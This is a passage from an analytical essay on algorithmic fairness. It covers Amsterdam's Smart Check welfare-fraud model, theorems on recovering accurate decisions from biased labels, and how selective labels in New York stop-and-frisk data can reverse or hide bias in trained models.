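Selective labels may explain why a model trained on the staff's own cases was biased in the opposite direction from the staff. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, a smaller share of those cases would turn out to be investigation-worthy, and the model would learn that features common among Dutch applicants signal low risk. The base rates of 47% and 60% fit this explanation, but they would also fit a real difference between the groups, or investigators who were stricter with foreigners.

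### Reweighting by nationality

The Smart Check team knew that the city would cancel the project unless they could correct the bias, so they reweighted the training data. They corrected for nationality only, dividing applicants into Western and non-Western.

| Staff's judgement in the training data | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy | weighted up | weighted down |
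| Not investigation-worthy | weighted down | weighted up |

The weights follow the same pattern as those for the lender's file, except that the model now predicts an unwelcome outcome. Since the model did not use nationality, the new weights could affect its scores only through the 15 features. Suppose that people with a non-Western nationality more often had many addresses on file. Giving less weight to their investigation-worthy cases would lower the risk the model assigns to having many addresses, and this would change the scores of all applicants with many addresses, whatever their nationality. Other features would then have more influence on the scores.

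Reweighting made the false positive share, the city's chosen measure, almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and largely closed the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model looked fairer than the caseworkers, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than they were.

But men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The first model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for other applicants, and reweighting widened the gap. The city did not notice, because its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

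Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials in a letter that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall but leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, where the bias would be hard to detect. The result for parents shows that his general worry was justified. Lighthouse's totals are not enough to test his specific examples, because they break applicants down by only one characteristic at a time.

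### Must one measure get worse when another improves?

Reweighting also substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, saying that reducing bias under one definition always increases it under another. This claim is stronger than Chouldechova's result, which shows that a model can't satisfy all the definitions at once. Under that result, a model could still move closer to one definition without moving away from the others.

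The first model's figures provide a counterexample. Out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged about 530, of whom 177 needed no investigation. Suppose the city had picked 53 of those 530 at random and cancelled their flags. The share of non-Dutch applicants flagged would have fallen from 53% to 48%, the false positive share from 17.7% to 15.9%, and the false positive rate from 43.9% to 39.5%. All three gaps with Dutch applicants would have narrowed. The gap in the false discovery rate would not have changed, because cancelling flags at random removes right and wrong flags in the same proportion, which leaves the non-Dutch rate at 33.3%.

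This would be a poor policy, since it would treat people differently by nationality and miss about 35 applications that needed investigation. But it shows that the wider gap in false discovery rates resulted from how the city corrected the model, and that another correction might have avoided it. The same is true of the harm to parents, which Lighthouse also counts among the "unavoidable tradeoffs". No theorem shows that treating nationalities more equally must hurt parents. The city could have measured the effect on them and looked for weights that limited it.

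### The live pilot

Sources give different dates for the pilot. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city's official description of Smart Check, gives April to July 2023. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives April to August, and Lighthouse gives June to August. According to the Pulitzer Center story, the city had planned to start in March and began with a limited set of applicants, whereas Lighthouse says the model checked every incoming application from June. The most likely explanation is that the pilot started with some applicants in the spring and expanded to all applications in the summer.

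The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. It increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and the applications it flagged were about as likely to need investigation as those caseworkers used to pick. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants.

| Who screened the applications | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
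|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

The city's own account, on Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable to the model. It reports that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The reported drop in false positives is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse's findings, because if the model flagged more people and was right about as often, the number of wrong flags must have gone up. Lighthouse's version seems more reliable because it is based on totals supplied by the city, while the city's summary gives no figures.

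It is also unclear how far the pilot compared the model with people. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a human reviewed the same applications, but Lighthouse writes that the model fully replaced manual screening, which left nothing to compare it with. The Algorithm Register describes a procedure that could explain both accounts. An enforcement employee checked each flagged application before any full investigation, and other staff could still refer applications that the model had not flagged. Because people reviewed applications only after the model had sorted them, the finding that the model did no better than caseworkers rests on the caseworkers' earlier results with other applicants.

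### Possible reasons for the reversal

Lighthouse blames the cut-off for the excess investigations. More than half of the cases in the model's training data were worth investigating, so the model greatly overestimated how common such cases would be in practice.

If half of the training cases needed investigation, compared with 7% of real applications, a score of 0.56 would mean roughly a 9% chance that a real application needed investigation. In the training data, that score would mean odds of about 1.27 to 1. Because the underlying odds are about 13 times lower among real applications (7 to 93 instead of 50 to 50), the same score would mean odds of only about 0.1 to 1 for them. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance of needing investigation, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94.

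The result of this calculation is probably exaggerated. The calculation uses the share of applications that caseworkers flagged as a stand-in for the share that needed investigation. It also assumes that people who needed no investigation looked the same in both sets of data, but those in the training data had all seemed suspicious to someone. Ordinary applicants would probably score lower. Still, the cut-off of 0.56 was almost certainly too low, which also made the pilot a poor test of the model's ability to pick out the right applications. With a stricter cut-off, the model would have flagged fewer people and probably been right more often.

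The cut-off does less to explain why the bias changed direction. If the only change had been that far fewer applicants needed investigation, the bias should have moved back towards *non-Dutch* applicants. In the earlier example, a model with equal false positive shares of 15% flagged 28% of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 37% of the non-Dutch ones. If those rates stayed the same and 93% of each group needed no investigation, the model would wrongly flag 26% of all Dutch applicants and 35% of all non-Dutch applicants. In the pilot, the model instead wrongly flagged a larger share of Dutch applicants.

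The applicants may have changed between the test, which used applications from 2021 and early 2022, and the pilot in 2023. If a feature such as the number of addresses had risen among Dutch applicants, or had come to mean something different, weights that balanced the groups in the test might not have done so in the pilot.

Another possibility is that the staff who reviewed the flags judged the groups differently. If they were quicker to see a reason to investigate foreigners, they would have recorded fewer of the flags on foreigners as mistakes, and the model would have seemed biased against Dutch nationals. That could also explain why the caseworkers seemed biased in the same direction. However, staff also reviewed the flags in the earlier test, in which the first model appeared biased against non-Dutch applicants. So this explanation works only if the reviewers' standards changed, or if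 the first model's bias was strong enough to outweigh theirs.

The gaps may also be partly due to chance, and Lighthouse's account gives no margin of error for them. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

Lighthouse obtained totals for the training data, the earlier test and the pilot, for the model before and after reweighting. The reweighted model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally in the test but not in the pilot, so reweighting alone did not cause the reversal. The totals cannot distinguish a change in the applicants from a change in how reviewers judged them. To do that, the city would have to compare individual records and have staff judge a sample of applications again without knowing the applicant's nationality or the model's score.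 The totals also cover only one cut-off, so they cannot show how the wrong flags would have been divided between the groups at a higher one.

The same kind of second review would have been useful before the reweighting. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) criticises methods that equalise error rates for ignoring why the rates differ, and adds that they may not help the right people if the labels are doubtful. Amsterdam had reason to doubt its labels, but it used reweighting to weaken the link between nationality and the label without finding out how much of that link came from mistaken labels.

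### Back to the caseworkers

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates this to the fall of 2024, apparently a slip for 2023.) Groot Wassink later told the city council that it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed enormous bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The council accepted the decision in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

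Some of the opposition did not depend on the test results. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, told the city in March 2022 to drop the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. It also objected to treating age as a sign of risk. The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. The proportionality argument would apply even to a model with no measurable bias, though it would be weaker if the model spared many people a needless investigation, as the city had hoped.

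De Zwart recommended in November 2023 that the city stop, because the algorithm would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that the algorithm was useful enough to justify that risk. He also doubted that the city should use past data to judge what its residents would do. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied for it.

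Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was less comfortable with the outcome. By stopping, the city went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that the model wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. Berkers pointed out that many of de Zwart's criticisms of the model also apply to the caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, and noted that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

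Berkers and Chen have a good point about bias, because the direction of the model's bias alone gave the city little reason to prefer its caseworkers. The model's poor performance was a better reason to stop using it. A model that flags more people than caseworkers do, without being right more often, puts more people through needless investigations, whatever their nationality. But the low cut-off may have caused much of this problem, and the city could have raised it, so de Koning's request for more time was also reasonable.

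In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article from Eindhoven University of Technology's news site, Cursor, Weerts says that fraud detection by algorithm should be possible in some cases if done properly. But that requires many experts and costs a lot, and Weerts suggests that it might be better to focus on preventing fraud.

Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, was not surprised by the pilot's results or by the finding that the caseworkers were biased. She said the council had always maintained that they were. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

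## A theorem on recovering accurate decisions from biased records

Amsterdam corrected its records without knowing how many of the labels were wrong. A fairness constraint on training can sometimes make that knowledge unnecessary. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained on biased records with an equal-opportunity constraint makes the same decisions as the best model trained on accurate records. The constraint then raises the model's true accuracy, even if it lowers accuracy on the biased records.

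### How a model comes to refuse a whole group

The theorem concerns an advantaged group, A, whose records are accurate, and a disadvantaged group, B, which makes up a share r of the population. Each group has a best rule, the most accurate way of deciding from the available features, and the two rules approve the same share of their groups. Each person's true outcome differs from the best rule's decision with probability η (eta), a noise rate between zero and one half that is the same for everyone in both groups. The groups therefore have equal base rates.

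Bias then enters B's records in two steps. For a lender, each person in B who would repay stays in the data with probability β_POS, and each who would default stays with probability β_NEG. The records then list a share ν (nu) of the remaining repayers as defaulters.

Suppose each group has 600 people, the best rule approves half of them, and η is one third. Of the 300 people in B whom the best rule approves, 200 repay and 100 default. If two thirds of B's repayers are missing from the data, about 67 repayers and 100 defaulters remain among those 300, so refusing all of them looks more accurate than approving them. The best rule already refuses the other 300, so ordinary training produces a model that refuses everyone in B.

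With an equal-opportunity constraint, a model can refuse everyone in B only if it also refuses everyone in A. Refusing everyone would make 400 errors on the biased records, because 300 people in A and 100 in B are recorded as repayers. The best rule makes about 333 errors, 200 in A and 133 in B, so constrained training produces it.

It can do so only if the best rule satisfies the constraint on the biased data. The best rule does, because the bias removes B's repayers at random. The 100 still on file are a representative sample of the original 300, and the best rule approves two thirds of them, the same share as in A.

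### The two conditions

Blum and Stangl prove that constrained training recovers the best rule if both of these inequalities hold:

(1−r)(1−2η) + r[(1−η)β_POS(1−2ν) − ηβ_NEG] > 0

(1−r)(1−2η) + r[(1−η)β_NEG − ηβ_POS(1−2ν)] > 0

The first inequality means that the best rule makes fewer errors on the biased records than refusing everyone, and the second means that it makes fewer than approving everyone. In both, the first term is the rule's advantage in group A, and the second is its advantage or disadvantage on group B's distorted records. If group A is large enough, the advantage there can outweigh a big apparent loss in B.

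The proof shows that no other alternative needs to be considered. A pair of rules that satisfies equal opportunity may approve some people whom the best rule would refuse and refuse others whom it would approve. Shrinking both kinds of departure together keeps the true positive rates fixed and lowers the recorded error, and this can continue until each group's rule is only too strict or only too lenient. Equal opportunity then forces the same departure in both groups. The recorded error changes linearly with the size of that departure, so it must be lowest either at zero departure, which is the best rule, or at the largest departure, which gives everyone the same decision.

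If B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both inequalities hold however severe the bias is, even if the records list 90% of B's repayers as defaulters. The lender would not need to know that figure.

When the first inequality fails, the constraint does harm. Suppose the groups are the same size, η is 30%, nobody is missing, and the records list 60% of B's repayers as defaulters. Ordinary training would refuse everyone in B, and constrained training would refuse everyone in the other group too.

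### A case where reweighting fails

Blum and Stangl compare the constraint with a form of reweighting that gives B's recorded repayers extra weight until B's repayment rate matches A's. This recovers the best rule if the only problem is missing repayers or the only problem is wrong labels, but it can fail when both occur.

In their counterexample, scaled here to 800 people in group B, the features predict repayment perfectly (η = 0), and a quarter of each group would repay.

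| Group B | True number | Recorded as repaid | Recorded as defaulted | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Would default | 600 | 0 | 200 | 400 |

The records show 100 repayments among 400 people, or 25%, the same rate as in A, so reweighting changes nothing. But the 200 people whom the best rule would approve now appear as 100 repayers and 100 defaulters, so a model does equally well on the records whether it approves or refuses them all.

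Slightly more bias breaks the tie, for example if the records list 110 repayers as defaulters and include only 160 of the true defaulters. The recorded repayment rate is still 25% (90 of 360), so reweighting again changes nothing, and the model refuses everyone in B.

The equal-opportunity constraint still works on this second file. If A has 2,400 people, of whom 600 repay, the best rule makes 110 errors on the records, all in B, while refusing everyone makes 690.

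Other fairness constraints would exclude the best rule. It violates demographic parity because it approves 200 of the 360 people on file in B, or 56%, compared with 25% in A. It also violates equalized odds because it approves 110 of B's 270 recorded defaulters and none of A's.

| Intervention | Only repayers missing | Only wrong labels | Missing people and wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-opportunity constraint | Recovers, if the inequalities hold | Recovers, if the inequalities hold | Recovers, if the inequalities hold |
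| Equalized-odds constraint | Recovers, if the inequalities hold | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers | Recovers | Can fail |

Wrong labels alone do not change whom a rule approves, so the best rule still approves the same share of each group. Blum and Stangl therefore go too far when they leave demographic parity out of their version of this table on the grounds that it fails under every kind of bias they study. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a condition under which a demographic-parity constraint succeeds. They apply it to missing records too, but the second file meets their condition and demographic parity fails on it. In their proof, they treat approval rates as the same in the biased and original data, which is untrue when repayers and defaulters go missing at different rates.

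### Equal base rates and equal noise

The assumption of equal base rates matters most. The lender with 800 past loans meets the theorem's other conditions if its records are accurate. Its best rule is to approve the high credit band, which is wrong for 25% of applicants in each group. But this rule approves 75% of group A and 25% of group B, so the base rates differ, and imposing equal opportunity raised the lender's errors from 200 to 267.

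Blum and Stangl concede that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but they point to others where the evidence supports the assumption, such as some offences with very unequal arrest rates. Their reweighting method depends on the assumption even more than the constraint does, because it uses A's repayment rate as B's true rate. The constraint does not need equal base rates if the features predict repayment perfectly.

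Equal opportunity can also exclude the best rule when the groups have equal base rates but unequal noise. Suppose half of each group repays, and the best rule approves half of each group but is always right about A and wrong about 20% of B. Its true positive rate is 100% in A and 80% in B, so equal opportunity excludes it. Thin credit files in B could cause such errors.

Sharma and Deshpande let the noise vary from person to person up to some ceiling, and obtain the same two inequalities with the ceiling in place of η. They infer from equal base rates and equal approval rates that the best rule satisfies equal opportunity. As the example of A and B shows, this does not always follow, so their result needs equal opportunity as a separate assumption.

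The assumptions about noise are unnecessary for a model that may pass uncertain cases to a person. If the best such model satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides, constrained training on biased data produces a model that makes the same decisions in those cases, provided the same inequalities hold. A version of the theorem also holds for any type of model, but it requires the best rule to withstand small distortions of the data, and B's repayers and defaulters to go missing at nearly the same rate.

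### Errors that follow a pattern

The theorem assumes that the bias affects all of B's repayers equally, whatever their features. Suppose instead that half of the 200 repayers in B live in one district, and the records list all 100 of them as defaulters. The number of wrong labels is the same as in the counterexample, but a model can fit these labels by refusing the whole district. Judged against the records, it would make no errors and have a true positive rate of 100% in both groups. But it would refuse half of B's actual repayers, and an audit using the same records would not detect this. Selective labels can create this pattern, since earlier decision-makers usually choose people by their features.

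The errors must also all be in the same direction. Suppose that in the original counterexample the records also listed 50 of B's defaulters as repayers. The best rule would approve 100 of B's 150 recorded repayers, or 67%, compared with 100% in A, so the constraint would exclude it. *GFLC* (2025), a paper on correcting labels, cites a 2021 analysis by Wang and colleagues that similarly found that parity constraints can make a model both less accurate and less fair when they ignore differences in label error between groups.

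Bias may also accumulate, for instance when one year's decisions become the next year's training data. Suppose B is 40% of the population, η is 25%, and in each round a quarter of B's remaining recorded repayers are relabeled as defaulters. By the first inequality, the constraint still recovers the best rule after six rounds, but after the seventh it leads the model to refuse everyone. Sharma and Deshpande conclude that recovery must eventually fail whenever each round also loses some of B's true defaulters. This seems too strong, because if each round dropped a random tenth of B's records, the rest would still be accurate, and with unlimited data the model would still find the best rule.

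Real lenders have limited data, and severe bias leaves few recorded repayers in group B for measuring whether the constraint is met. If the records listed 95% of 200 repayers as defaulters, only ten would remain, and the decision on each would change B's measured true positive rate by ten percentage points. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that limited data can create disparities between groups even when the labels are clean and a perfect rule exists. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show how large the disparity would be in ordinary lending data.

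### When the data contain too few people from one group

Under-representation may do less damage than wrong labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments on several data sets in which changing a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative widened the gap in true positive rates much more than under-representing the group did.

In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) study data that describe each group accurately but contain the groups in the wrong proportions. They first consider requiring a model to have equal error rates across groups. Suppose an ordinary model is wrong about 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority, while a model constrained in this way is wrong about 18% of each. The constrained model makes fewer errors overall only if the majority is less than 60% of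 the people the model will actually judge. The constraint may therefore reduce accuracy if the data under-represent the minority only slightly.

Maity and colleagues give an exact condition for recovering the best rule under equalized odds and similar measures. They too assume that the best rule on unbiased data is fair. They split the distortion in the data into two parts. The fairness constraint cancels one part, however large it is, and the other must be too small to change which rule is best. For equalized odds, it is enough that the data has the right overall shares of repayers and defaulters, even if the mix of groups within each is badly wrong. Without such a condition, the constraint can make a model less accurate even if the best rule is fair.

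Their simulation fits the theory. The two groups were the same size in the true population, but one made up as little as 2% of the training data. The constrained model's accuracy hardly changed as that share fell. At 2%, the ordinary model was about 75% accurate, because it misjudged everyone in one of the four combinations of group and outcome.

They also trained both models on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants. On a test sample with equal numbers from four groups defined by race and sex, the constrained model was 65.2% accurate and the ordinary one 63.4%. On test data with the original proportions, the ordinary model was slightly more accurate, at 66.8% against 66.0%. Rebalancing corrects only the sizes of the groups. The labels are still based on recorded reoffending, so the result does not show that the constraint corrects for biased policing.

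### Repairing the data to describe a fairer world

Theorems like these support leaving the records alone. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) argues for repairing them, but with a different aim. The goal is to obtain data from a "fictitious and normatively desired" world, where group membership has no effect on the outcome, either directly or through things such as debt. Base rates are equal in that world by definition, so demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity can all hold at once.

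To approximate it, they draw a causal graph showing which features group membership affects. Like the feature editing described earlier, one of their two methods preserves each person's rank within their group. But it edits only the disadvantaged group's records, and it changes the labels as well as the affected features.

In a simulated lending problem, where researchers could generate the fair world directly, models trained on the original data had gaps of up to 22 percentage points on four fairness measures. With repaired data, no gap exceeded four points. Both sets of models ranked applicants about equally well.

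They then used 83,808 mortgage applications made in Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of applications from White applicants and 48.6% of those from Black applicants. Repair cut the largest gap from 19 percentage points to less than three. A standard measure of ranking quality, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, barely fell, from 0.716 to 0.712 or 0.713 depending on the method.

The mortgage result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Leininger and colleagues scored the repaired models on repaired test data. The score shows that a model can predict the repaired outcomes, but nobody knows what the true outcomes would be in a fair world. They also found that models trained under a stricter parity constraint do better on the repaired data, but this confirms only that the repair produced data in which parity holds.

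The label in the mortgage data also records the lender's decision, not whether the borrower repaid. If loan officers turned down Black applicants who were as creditworthy as the White applicants they approved, the repaired labels may be closer to the truth. But if Black applicants had higher debts because of past discrimination, equalising those debts in the data would not make them better able to repay.

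Leininger and colleagues acknowledge that they make a value judgement by treating every effect of group membership as unjust, and they note that other versions of the method could leave some effects in place. Their approach therefore resembles the moral version of "we're all equal", whereas Blum and Stangl rely on the factual one. Leininger and colleagues also warn that a wrong causal graph can make the repair less effective.

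### Choosing the labels to test on

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, prove that there are always ideal data distributions on which a classifier can be both optimally fair and optimally accurate. They argue that researchers should measure accuracy on ideal, unbiased data. This is right if the ideal data describe the people the model will classify. But such distributions always exist, so their existence is not evidence that a lender's actual applicants resemble one.

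*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property-tax assessments, cites earlier studies of real applications in which researchers made models both fairer and more accurate by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in the data they had.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reports a rare test on data with both biased and unbiased labels. The unbiased labels recorded whether students had passed an exam. The biased labels came from an earlier study, in which people predicted the exam results from the students' features after being primed in a way that biased their predictions against male students. The paper's new method, which explicitly models how the bias arose, was trained on the biased labels and predicted the real results better than standard bias-mitigation methods did. The standard methods appeared to do better when measured against the biased labels, so someone without the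 exam results would have chosen the wrong method.

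## Police searches in New York: when biased selection misleads a model

Blum and Stangl's theorem assumes that group B's repayers go missing from the records at random. In practice, someone usually decides whose outcome to find out. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) uses police searches to show that if that person was biased against a group, a model trained on the records can favor that group. This contradicts the common "bias in, bias out" view that the model will be biased against the group too.

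Under New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, police could stop, question and search people on the street. They learned whether someone was carrying contraband, such as a weapon, only by searching, so the data has labels only for people they chose to search. A federal court ruled the practice discriminatory in 2013. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) uses 2.7 million stops from 2008 to 2012 to estimate how likely a pedestrian had to be to carry a weapon before officers frisked them. Within the same precinct, this threshold was consistently lower for Black and Hispanic pedestrians than for White ones. In *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, Yuan and Ye (2026) compared stops in daylight with stops after dark, when race is harder to see, and detected further disparities. Their method assumes that officers' thresholds never rise in the dark.

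### A lower threshold for one group

In Rambachan and Roth's model, an officer gains 1 from finding contraband and pays a cost c for each search. A biased officer also gains τ (tau) from searching a Black pedestrian. The officer therefore searches when

chance of contraband ≥ c − τR

where R is 1 for Black pedestrians and 0 for White ones. If c is 0.4 and τ is 0.25, the officer searches White pedestrians who seem at least 40% likely to be carrying something, and Black pedestrians who seem at least 15% likely.

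Officers judge the chance that a pedestrian is carrying contraband partly from signals that the data lack, such as nervous behaviour. Imagine 100 Black pedestrians whose recorded features are identical. To an officer, 20 look very suspicious (each with a 50% chance of carrying contraband), 30 look slightly suspicious (20%) and 50 do not look suspicious (4%). In all, 18 of the 100 are carrying contraband. Another 100 pedestrians are White but otherwise the same.

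The table gives the risk that three different models would predict for the Black pedestrians.

| Officers' bias (τ) | Trained on search results | Trained to predict the search | Counting unsearched people as innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (10 of 20) | 20% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 32% (16 of 50) | 50% | 16% |
| 0.4 | 18% (18 of 100) | 100% | 18% |

The predictions for the White pedestrians are always those in the first row.

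### Why more bias makes the first model more lenient

Suppose unbiased officers search only the 20 most suspicious people in a group of 100 and find contraband on 10. A model trained on those results predicts a 50% risk for all 100, because its data does not distinguish between them. Biased officers also search the 30 slightly suspicious people, who are less likely to be carrying contraband, so the prediction falls to 32%. If officers search everyone, the prediction falls to 18%, the true rate for the group.

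The general argument is short. Call the average risk among Black pedestrians with the same recorded features μ, and let u be the amount that unrecorded signals add to or subtract from a person's risk. The officer searches when μ + u ≥ c − τ, or equivalently when u ≥ c − τ − μ. A model trained on the search results learns

μ + the average u among those searched

Raising τ lowers the threshold for u. Anyone newly searched has a lower u than everyone the officers were already searching, so the average u among those searched falls or stays the same. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. It requires unrecorded signals, because without them u would be zero and the officers' bias would not affect the prediction. Nothing changes for White pedestrians, since τ does not apply to them.

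If the city then used the model trained on unbiased officers' results to choose whom to search, with a cut-off of 40%, it would search all 200 people. With the same cut-off, the model trained with τ at 0.25 would lead it to search every White pedestrian and no Black pedestrians. Bias reversal may also be why Amsterdam's first model was biased in the opposite direction from its caseworkers.

The reversal also occurs when bias produces fewer labels for a group instead of more. A loan officer who is biased against group B approves only its strongest applicants. They repay unusually well, so a model trained on them is too optimistic about the rest of the group. As in the search example, bias makes the model more favourable to the group, but here it makes the predictions less accurate instead of more. By the same reasoning, a lender that deliberately approved weaker applicants from group B could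 end up with a model that is harsher on the group.

### Two models that inherit the bias

A model trained to predict whether officers will search a pedestrian learns the officers' habits. As officers lower their threshold for searching Black pedestrians, they search a larger share of them, and the model's predicted probability of a search rises too. Rambachan and Roth note that developers often train hiring models on past human decisions in the same way.

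The third model counts anyone officers did not search as innocent, so it learns how often a person was both searched and found with contraband. An extra search can add a find but never remove one, so this prediction also rises with bias. Medical data can have the same problem when untested people count as healthy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) calls this "disparate censorship" when it affects some groups more than others. In the example, the prediction for Black pedestrians is correct at the highest level of bias. The model is unfair because it predicts only 10% for White pedestrians, although 18% of them are carrying contraband too.

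| What the model predicts | Training sample | Effect of more bias against Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds contraband | People searched | Reversal: predicted risk falls |
| Whether officers search the person | Everyone | Inheritance: predicted risk rises |
| Whether officers search the person and find contraband | Everyone | Inheritance: predicted risk rises |

The choice of target also determines what a data repair will do. Suppose τ is 0.25 and the city uses Kamiran and Calders' reweighting to remove the link between race and the label. The prediction for Black pedestrians falls from 50% to 35% in the second model and from 16% to 13% in the third, but rises from 32% to 37% in the first. Each repaired model treats the two groups equally, which is right here only because the example gives them the same true risk. If the city assumed its first model was too harsh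 on Black pedestrians and lowered their scores, it would widen a gap that already favoured them. Reweighting also leaves the first model's predictions at about twice the true risk of 18%, because the file contains no results for the people officers left alone.

### The stop-and-frisk simulation

Rambachan and Roth tested their argument on New York's records for 2008 to 2013, which they say cover over 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches. The number of stops seems high compared with the 2.7 million counted for 2008 to 2012, but the simulation uses only the searches. They kept the searches of Black and non-Hispanic White pedestrians, split these searches in half, and used the first half to estimate each person's chance of carrying contraband from everything on file, including the officer's stated reason for the stop.

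In the second half, they "undid" some searches by treating a person as searched only if the estimated chance was above a cut-off for that person's race. They moved the two cut-offs in opposite directions, which kept half of the people searched while raising the Black share of searches from 80% to 95%. Then they trained the three kinds of model without the officers' stated reasons, which stood in for the unrecorded signals.

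As the simulated bias grew, the model trained on search results placed fewer Black pedestrians in the top half of predicted risk, while the other two models placed more there. This shows that the effect can occur with real features and limited data. It does not show that New York's officers followed the assumed search rule, because the simulation imposed that rule.

### When the reversal may not hold

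The theory assumes that search results are recorded accurately. If officers planted evidence on Black pedestrians or ignored contraband on White ones, the labels would be wrong as well as selectively collected, and a model would learn those errors. Rambachan and Roth also study only one kind of discrimination, in which officers assess risk correctly and then apply a lower search threshold to one group. The result still holds with some random error in the officers' assessments, but they warn that stereotypes, or assessments that are less reliable for one group, might lead to different conclusions.

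Leaving race out of the model can also change the result. The reversal still occurs if other features reveal race perfectly. Otherwise, the result depends on where the extra searches happen. If officers search more Black pedestrians in a mostly White district and find little, the model predicts lower risk for the whole district, and most of the people who benefit are White.

Rambachan and Roth also don't claim that the resulting rule is fair. They argue that if a model trained on data from more biased officers is unfair to Black pedestrians, a model trained on data from less biased officers must be at least as unfair to them. Either model could still lead police to search far too many people. In the example, the model trained on unbiased officers' results would have police search five times as many people as those officers did.

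### Fair in the file but not in the city

Rambachan and Roth's models have no fairness constraint. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows that even a model adjusted to be fair on selectively collected records can be unfair to the population it will be used on.

Suppose there are 1,000 innocent Black people and 1,000 innocent White people, and a model gives 100 in each group a high risk score. Police have searched all the high scorers and all 900 low-scoring Black people, but only 100 of the 900 low-scoring White people.

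| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Black, in the file | White, in the file | Black, in the population | White, in the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every high scorer | 10% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Adjust until the rates in the file match | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2% |

Flagging every high scorer treats innocent people in both groups equally. But the file contains only 200 innocent White people, half of whom are high scorers, so the model seems biased against White people. To equalise the flagging rates in the file, the city flags only 20 of the 100 high-scoring White people. This creates a real disparity against the group that police searched more heavily.

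Kallus and Zhou say the White group has received more "benefit of the doubt". They prove that when one group has received more of it over a wide enough range of scores, equalising true positive rates on the selected data disadvantages the other group. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, equalising the two groups' true positive rates on past loans at any value between 58% and 95% left the disadvantaged group worse off among all applicants.

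They also trained a model on stop-and-frisk data to choose whom to stop and search for weapons, and adjusted it to target 11% of innocent people in every racial group in that data. When they estimated the rates for the city's whole population, the rate was still 11% for non-Hispanic White people, but 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for White Hispanic people. Requiring equalized odds narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

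These figures are rough because Kallus and Zhou had no data on people whom police never stopped. They reweighted the stops to match the city's population by race and precinct, assuming that everyone within each race and precinct resembled the people stopped, even in the recorded reasons for suspicion. That is hard to believe, since most pedestrians do nothing to prompt a stop. The gaps mainly reflect where police stopped people.

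The two papers make opposite assumptions about how officers choose whom to search. Kallus and Zhou assume that, apart from chance, selection depends only on recorded features, so a person's score is correct and only the error rates measured in the file are misleading. Rambachan and Roth assume that officers use unrecorded signals, which makes the scores wrong. The officers' stated reasons are ordinary features in one paper and stand in for hidden signals in the other. Yet both identify a similar danger. Searching many low-risk Black pedestrians makes the group look less risky in the file, and a correction based on the file can remove that advantage.

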